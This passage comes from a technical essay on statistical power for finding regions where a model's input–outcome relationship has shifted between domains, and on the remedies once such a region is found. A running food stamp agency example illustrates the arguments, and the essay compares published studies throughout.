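A matching lower bound shows that no other method can do much better in general. For some families of regions of complexity about d, if μ/σ is below a constant times this threshold, every method makes at least k errors with probability at least one quarter. Reporting no region also makes exactly k errors.

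With 1,000 target households, 100 of them in cell 4, the threshold is √(2 × 2.3/100) = 0.21 for ranges of one covariate and 0.64 for rules with limits on nine covariates. If we rank households within their own cells, the mean z-score in cell 4 is about 0.53. So if the unknown constant were 1, the agency could find the cell by searching over need alone but not over all nine covariates. With 100 target households, the threshold would be 0.68 even for need alone.

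These figures cannot be used to calculate sample sizes, because Ali and colleagues do not give the constants. Real z-scores also depend on each other, and a change is rarely equally strong throughout a region. But the comparisons hold whatever the constants are. If the region's share of the target stays the same, quadrupling the number of labels halves the smallest detectable change. Searching over nine covariates instead of one takes nine times as many labels.

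In this model, locating a region requires a signal of about the same order as detecting that one exists. Singh and colleagues argue that testing for a region takes less data than estimating it, because a test can reject the null hypothesis without identifying everyone affected. Both can be true, because two requirements of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor.

### Dividing the data between search and test

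With sample splitting, cases used for the search can't be used for the test. Suppose there are 100 separate candidate regions, each with 86 labels per domain, and the rate fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in only one of them. The analyst picks the region with the largest standardised gap in the search data and tests only that region on the remaining data.

| Share of data used for the search | Search picks the right region | Test then detects the change | Both |
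|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 97% | 22% |
| 50% | 62% | 87% | 54% |
| 80% | 86% | 49% | 42% |

Searching with too little data usually leads the analyst to test the wrong region, while searching with too much doesn't leave enough to confirm the right one. Testing all 100 regions on all the data with a Bonferroni correction would detect the change 80% of the time, so even the best of these splits is a poor choice when the regions can be listed beforehand.

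*Cross-fitting* reduces the loss by swapping the parts so that the test uses every case once. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes how this recovers the full sample size for estimating an average. The gain can be large when the first part of the data only supplies weights. Lee and colleagues simulated data with a bounded density ratio and a sample size of 1,000. A kernel test that compares blocks of cases detected a shift in the mean 46% of the time with a single equal split and 74% of the time with two-fold cross-fitting. The false rejection rate was close to 5% in both cases.

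Cross-fitting a *region* is harder because each part of the data may suggest a different one. A combined result is therefore evidence that the search finds real changes, not that any one region is right. The results also depend on each other, because the outcomes that test one region helped choose another. Wager (2024) studies this problem for treatments whose effects vary between patients in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*. He warns that simply combining the results from all parts isn't valid. Taking their median is valid but loses power.

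Wager recommends a sequential approach. With the data split into three parts, the analyst searches the first and tests on the second, then searches the first two and tests on the third. Each test uses only cases that had no influence on the choice being tested, so the results can be validly combined. In simulations in *Comment on "Sequential validation of treatment heterogeneity"* (2025), this had more power than training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest. Repeating it over 100 random splits raised power further and greatly reduced false rejections. With two domains, the analyst would also have to adjust for covariate shift.

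Splitting the data into more parts leaves more data for each search. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) reports that cross-fitting was more efficient than a single split with training and test sets of similar size. But if the analyst computes a separate p-value on each part and applies a Bonferroni correction, more parts mean smaller test samples and a stricter threshold. *AICO* (2025), which tests whether a model's inputs matter, describes this trade-off and suggests that five parts are enough in practice. Averaging over several parts also makes the result depend less on any one split.

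### What lowers power in practice

The figure of 36 labels assumes that the analyst tests exactly the right region. If a rule covers cells 3 and 4 together, the average gap is only 10 points, and the agency needs about 1,200 random target labels instead of 360, even after adjusting for the mix of cells. If the rule covers only half of cell 4, the agency needs about 720.

So a rule that is too broad or too narrow can hurt detection more than testing many regions does. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Optimal subgroup selection*, study a related limit. They look for the largest simple region in which the mean outcome is above a threshold everywhere, with a guaranteed probability of being right. The best possible accuracy depends on how smoothly the mean varies and how well simple sets can approximate the true region. A search for a regression gap should face the same two difficulties.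 If the gap fades gradually to zero, cases near the region's border carry little information about where the border lies. If the border is diagonal, a decision tree needs many cuts to approximate it.

Poor overlap reduces the number of useful labels. If a third of the target households in a region have no comparable source household, 54 must be labeled to get 36 that do. Hickey and colleagues recommend enlarging the sample for a similar reason in studies that match treated patients with untreated ones.

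Extreme weights have the same effect even when every case has some counterpart. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a case's weight. When we weight the target in the food stamp example to match the source, 1,000 target households count as about 770. In Lee and colleagues' simulation where the means of four covariates differ by one standard deviation, 2,000 target cases count as about 37. This helps explain why their classifier and kernel tests almost never detected the change in that simulation.

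Estimating the weights also uses up data. In the block test with a bounded ratio, raising the share of data used for estimation from 50% to 80% reduced power from 82% to 34% at a sample size of 2,000. The false rejection rate was already below 5% with the equal split, so the extra data had no benefit, unlike in the kernel test that uses all pairs of cases.

Target labels can also be less informative when they come in groups. If the agency collects outcomes from a few local offices, households from the same office may resemble each other. Naqvi and colleagues multiply the required number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 20 households per office and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so cell 4 needs about 70 labels instead of 36.

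When several of these problems occur together, even thousands of cases may not be enough to detect a change reliably. In one such simulation, SHIFT detected a change that affected 7.8% of cases only 56% of the time.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the agency has 250 source labels in cell 4, with a recipient rate of 0.8, and ten target labels, six of them recipients. The rate falls by 20 points, with a standard error of about 16, so the test doesn't reject. But even if the true target rate were 0.5, a test with these sample sizes would miss the change more than half the time, so the result is no reason for the agency to treat the old relationship as valid in cell 4.

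The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 11. If the agency instead had 1,000 labels from each state in the cell, with rates of 0.80 and 0.79, the test would still not reject, but the interval would run from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 2.5. If the agency only cares about changes of at least ten points, it can rule one out in the second case but not in the first.

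The agency could also calculate the power after the fact. This calculation is useful if it is based on a difference that would matter in practice, but not if it is based on the observed difference, because, as Naqvi and colleagues explain, the result then adds nothing to the p-value.

Estimating a gap takes more labels than detecting it. With 36 labels per domain and observed rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the interval for the fall runs from 9 to 51 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10 points takes about 158 labels per domain, or 1,580 random target labels for cell 4. An agency that wants to rule out a harmful change should plan for interval width as well as power.

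An analyst who reports intervals for 100 regions and wants all of them to be right in 95% of studies can use 3.48 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The largest fall in any of these intervals is then an upper limit on the average fall in each region, but not on the fall in smaller groups within a region. Likewise, an interval for the one region that a search selected doesn't limit the fall in regions the search didn't select. No amount of data can rule out a change at every covariate value unless the analyst assumes something about how smoothly the relationship varies, for the same reason that a test valid for every distribution has no power.

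## What can be done once a region is found?

If the agency confirms on new households that the food stamp rate fell in cell 4, it can collect more labels there, record a variable that explains the fall, repair the data or the model, or stop using the model for those households. These responses take different amounts of effort, so Cai and colleagues suggest first finding out which kind of shift caused the loss of accuracy. Reweighting the source data takes little effort, for example, but it can't correct a conditional shift, because 80% of the source households in cell 4 receive food stamps no matter how much weight the agency gives them.

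### Collecting labels in the region

Liu and colleagues tried this on their income data. They trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost on data from 20,000 Californians. They then added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico, chosen either at random or from the region their tree had found. The labels from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones, and the pattern was similar with 100, 200 and 300 labels. Liu and colleagues show the accuracies only as bars without printed values, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

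The search for the region also used labels for 4,000 Puerto Ricans. Someone with that many labels could train on all of them, which would probably help more than adding another 250. The experiment suggests that a label from a known region is more useful than a random one, but it doesn't show that finding the region first reduces the total number of labels needed.

Ali and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a model that predicts household wealth from satellite images of 23 African countries, four of which were missing from the training data. They used their scan statistic to find a region with large errors, then retrained the model with extra labels from three different places. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over ten runs, when the region could contain at most 10% of the target.

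| Extra labels | Error, all countries | Error, four new countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259 | 0.333 |
| Random | 0.227 | 0.323 |
| Near the cases with the largest errors | 0.226 | 0.323 |
| From the region | 0.216 | 0.303 |

Random labels gave nearly three quarters of the improvement over all countries, but only a third of it in the four new ones. Ali and colleagues tried five region sizes, and labels from the region did better than random labels at every one. The gains were much smaller with Amazon reviews, where the model predicts a star rating from the text. Accuracy was 72.9% with no extra labels, 73.1% with random ones and 73.3% with labels from the region. Neither experiment isolates conditional shift, because the scan also picks out unfamiliar kinds of cases and cases that were always hard.

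How the analyst uses the new labels also matters. Suppose the rate in cell 4 had fallen to 0.3, so that the model should now predict no food stamps there. The source has 250 households in the cell, 200 of them recipients. If we add target households to the existing training data, the combined rate drops below one half only after we have added about 375. If we instead ignore the source households in that cell, 36 target labels give the right prediction about 99% of the time.

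There is a large literature on choosing which target cases to label, but Liu and colleagues point out that it usually assumes a restricted kind of shift, such as covariate shift alone. A recent example is the method of Guo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Transport Weights*. It chooses target cases to label, and weights for all the labelled cases, by minimising

Σ π(s, t) c(s, t) + λ Σ w(s)².

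Here c(s, t) is the distance between a labelled case s and a target case t, π(s, t) is the amount of t's weight assigned to s, and w(s) is the total weight on s. The first sum is small when every target case has a labelled case nearby, and the second is small when no labelled case carries too much weight. On three image recognition tasks, labelling 50 cases from a pool of 52,252 raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points over training on the source data alone.

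This method would prioritize the wrong cells for our agency. Suppose there are 1,000 source households and the cells are far apart. Cell 4 already has more source households per target household than any other cell, so the method would buy about 1,500 labels in cells 1 to 3 before its first in cell 4. It doesn't use outcomes, so it can't detect that the source labels in cell 4 are out of date.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied conditional shift in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote each row of a census table as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers for one state. They then adjusted the network using labelled data from 32 people in another state. This raised performance at predicting public health insurance by an average of 1.2 points over 2,550 pairs of states, and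 by 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. The gains were larger where the conditional shift was stronger.

Even the unadjusted networks used 32 target labels, to choose settings such as the learning rate. With 64 labels, adjusting the network with half and choosing settings with the other half worked better on two of the three tasks than choosing settings with all 64. Zeng and colleagues did not select labels from a particular region, so we don't know whether 32 labels from the right region would work even better.

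### Recording a missing covariate

Sometimes the relationship seems to change only because a covariate is missing from the data. Suppose that in both states, 90% of the households in cell 4 without savings receive food stamps, and 10% of those with savings do. If an eighth of the source households in the cell have savings and half of the target households do, the overall rates are 0.8 and 0.5. Once the agency records savings, a model trained only on the source makes errors on 10% of the target households in cell 4 instead of 50%. The agency needs no target labels for this, but it must also find out which households in its existing source data had savings. If the two states have different rules, recording more about each household will not remove the difference.

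Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the income model after noticing that their region contained educated people in jobs that need communication skills, and that Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. This reduced the accuracy loss in Puerto Rico by about eight points. They state that the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, but the accuracies they print give slightly smaller losses of 9.6 points (81.4 − 71.8) without the new variable and 1.8 points (81.5 − 79.7) with it.

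Adding English proficiency as a covariate raised accuracy by 7.9 points in Puerto Rico but by only 0.1 in California, the source. An analyst who chose covariates by how much they help in the source would probably have left it out. The model could presumably learn from the minority of Californians with limited English and apply that to the many Puerto Ricans who also have limited English.

This doesn't prove that language explains the difference in incomes. Since 89% of the Puerto Ricans in the data earn $50,000 or less, predicting a low income for all of them would be right 89% of the time, which is still better than the improved model. Almost any variable that led the model to predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico would have raised its accuracy. The same caveat applies to the 250 extra labels, which came from a group where the Californian model probably predicted too many high incomes. A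 better check would be to add English proficiency to the covariates, repeat the search for regions, and see whether the old region disappears.

The variable also didn't significantly help a model trained in California and used in South Dakota. Most South Dakotans speak English well, so a difference in English proficiency can't explain much there. Adding a missing covariate found for one target domain may therefore not help in another.

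The missing variable may be impossible to record. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) considers an analyst with a limited budget who can acquire only imperfect proxies for that variable, along with outcome labels. The method starts with a model trained on several source domains, acquires data on the most informative target cases, and updates the model. The data determine the right predictor only under a technical condition on how the domains are related.

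Zeng and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute, a Wikipedia description of each state's economy. Adding it raised the F1 score for insurance by an average of 1.4 points when they also adjusted the network to the target. But everyone in a state gets the same description, so it gives no information about how people in the region differ from their neighbours.

### Repairing the data

Before changing a model, it helps to check that the covariates mean the same thing in both domains. In their readmission study, Singh and colleagues corrected mismatched counts of emergency visits without new labels or retraining. They report only the covariate test after the correction, not the outcome test, so some of the conditional shift may have remained.

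Retraining could have hidden this fault. Suppose the second hospital's system records only half of the visits. Patients with four visits then appear to have two, and they are readmitted more often than patients at the first hospital who really had two. A retrained model would learn that two recorded visits mean high risk. If someone later fixed the records, the model would overestimate the risk of every patient with two visits.

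### Updating the model only in the region

When the relationship really has changed, one option is to retrain the model for everybody. Singh and colleagues compared this with a narrower update of the insurance model they had moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. They fitted a new model whose inputs were the old model's predictions and the demographic variables SHIFT had flagged. They used it only for people in the group SHIFT had found and kept the old model for everybody else.

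They fitted both updates to 2,000 people from Louisiana and evaluated them on another 2,440. The table shows the AUC, the probability (in percent) that a model gives a higher score to a random person with public insurance than to a random person without it. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Model | Everyone | Group the old model failed | Group that full retraining harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | Not reported |
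| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Updated in the region | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

The targeted update was clearly better than the old model. Its advantage over full retraining is less certain because the intervals overlap. Both updated models made predictions for the same people, so an interval for the difference would be more informative, but Singh and colleagues don't give one. In the group where the old model failed, the two updates performed about equally well.

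The last column provides the main argument for the targeted update, but also the weakest evidence. Its intervals are about 35 points wide, so the group must contain few people, or few with one of the two outcomes. Singh and colleagues found this group by running SHIFT again to look for people harmed by retraining. If they used the same people to measure the harm, 41.8 probably exaggerates it. They don't describe a similar search for people harmed by the targeted update. There could be some in the updated group, since it covers half of the target.

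Still, retraining is likely to hurt some groups when target labels are scarce. Suppose our agency has 250 source labels in each cell and 100 random target labels, about ten of them in cell 4. If it keeps all the source rates, their mean squared error over the target's households is 0.0098, almost entirely from cell 4. Replacing every rate with one estimated from the target lowers the error only to 0.0089, because cell 4 improves but the other three get noisier. Replacing only the rate in cell 4 lowers it to 0.0032.

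With 1,000 target labels, replacing every rate gives an error of 0.0009, and replacing only the rate in cell 4 gives an error of 0.0010. So a targeted update is most useful when labels are scarce, which is also when the right region is hardest to find.

One can also limit the update without defining a region. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proposes MARLA, which finds cases where a trained classifier gives the true label a low probability. It then learns a correction to the classifier's scores that can vary in only a few directions, which preserves most of the old model's behaviour. An analyst interested in conditional shift would first have to subtract the errors the model already made on similar source cases, as with a tree fitted to the source model's errors.

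### When refitting is worthwhile

Ali and colleagues also use their idealised model of the scan to work out when refitting in a region helps. The old model's average error in the k changed cases is μ, and σ is the noise. Keeping the old model gives a total squared error of kμ². Refitting adds a single correction to the old model, equal to its average error in the region the scan found.

If the analyst knew the region in advance, estimating this average would leave an expected total squared error of only σ², so refitting would help whenever μ/σ is greater than 1/√k. When the analyst has to find the region in the same data, refitting is sure to help only if μ/σ is above roughly the threshold for locating the region. Ali and colleagues show that no method can do much better in general.

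With 1,000 target households, 100 of them in cell 4, the threshold is 0.10 if the agency already knows the region. The rough figures from earlier were 0.21 for a search over need alone and 0.64 for a search over nine covariates. An agency that learns about the new rule from a caseworker can therefore benefit from refitting after a much smaller change than an agency that has to find it in the data.

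Refitting helped less on real data. Ali and colleagues found regions where their COVID-19 forecasts for American counties did badly, fitted separate models there and combined them in four ways, each with three limits on region size. They measured median error relative to a forecast of no change from the previous week, so lower is better. A single national model scored 0.791, and using the regions beat it in four of the twelve cases. The largest improvement was 0.005 and the largest deterioration was 0.043. Within the difficult regions, however, the local models did better, at least in the one setting that Ali and colleagues plotted.

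### Restricting where the model is used

If the agency can't repair the model yet, it can stop using the model in the region and send those cases to caseworkers. Suppose there are 1,000 target households and caseworkers always decide correctly. The table shows what happens if the agency draws the region's boundary in different places.

| Households sent to caseworkers | Reviews | Unaffected households reviewed | Affected households left to the model | Wrong decisions |
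|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 330 |
| Half of cell 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 305 |
| Cell 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

With the wide boundary, caseworkers review 200 households for which nothing changed. Those reviews still prevent errors, because the model was already wrong about 40% of the households in cell 3. A review there prevents 0.4 errors on average, compared with 0.5 in cell 4. If the rate in cell 4 had fallen only to 0.7, the model would be wrong about 30% of the households there, and reviews would prevent more errors in cells 2 and 3, where nothing changed. An agency deciding where to use caseworkers should look at the model's current error in the target, as well as how much that error has risen.

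Caseworkers also make mistakes. If they are wrong about 25% of households, reviewing cell 4 still prevents 25 errors, but reviewing cell 1 would add 20, because the model is wrong about only 20% of the households there. A boundary that is much too wide can therefore add errors as well as waste time.

The agency will be unsure about some households near the boundary. Suppose the model would be wrong about such a household 20% of the time under the old relationship and 50% of the time under the new one. If a wrong decision costs as much as four reviews and caseworkers are always right, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 25%, which happens once there is more than a one in six chance that the new relationship applies. So when errors are expensive, the agency should make the region wide enough to include households it is unsure about. The two rules for Puerto Rico started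 at ages 31 and 39, so a caseworker should usually review someone aged 35 who met the other conditions.

A classifier can also abstain on individual cases by returning both "yes" and "no" when its score does not clearly favour either. If any shift is possible, the limit that Han and colleagues proved for label-free rules means that setting the threshold for abstaining requires a labelled sample from the target. The number of labels needed per class grows with 1/ε², where ε is the accepted error in how often the returned set contains the true label, so halving ε takes four times as many labels.

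How the agency handles the excluded cases also affects what it can learn. If caseworkers decide on the households in cell 4, their decisions provide new labels from the region where labels are needed. By contrast, a bank that refuses loans to everyone in a region never finds out who would have repaid, so it can't tell when to lift the restriction.

### Privacy, unequal service and outdated regions

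All these responses single out a group of people. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting data in a region may raise privacy concerns for marginalised groups, and that careless use of the regions could harm vulnerable people. They also mention *predatory inclusion*, giving a disadvantaged group access to something on exploitative terms.

How much targeted collection adds to the burden on households depends on what we compare it with. To get 36 labels from cell 4, the agency can ask 36 of the 100 households there or a random 360 of all 1,000. A household in cell 4 has a 36% chance of being asked in both cases, and the targeted sample spares everyone else. But if the agency is going to collect 100 labels either way, a random sample would include only about ten households from cell 4, while a targeted one would include all 100, so the neediest households would do all the work of improving the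 model. They would also get most of the benefit if the agency uses the labels to fix it.

Restricting the model's use in a region can treat people unequally. Both of Liu and colleagues' rules for Puerto Rico apply only to women. If a lender used such a rule to decide which applications need a manual check, women with degrees and full-time jobs would wait longer than men with the same education and hours. Leaving sex out of the rule would treat them alike, but it would also send many men to manual review even though the relationship may have changed less for them. If the lender kept using the model for everybody, the women in the region would get worse predictions than other applicants. A fast manual check is easier to defend than a refusal, and the lender should compare waiting times and outcomes inside and outside the region.

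Regions also go out of date. In Ali and colleagues' forecasts, the most difficult region moved across the country in January 2021, covered Michigan in mid-April and included Arkansas and Missouri at the end of August. Extra labels or a special model for Michigan would have been little use by then. Eligibility rules change less often than an epidemic does, but the target state could repeal its stricter rule. A model updated for cell 4 would then be wrong in the other direction. The agency would need about 36 new target labels to check whether the rate is back at 0.8, and it would already have them if caseworkers were still deciding those cases.
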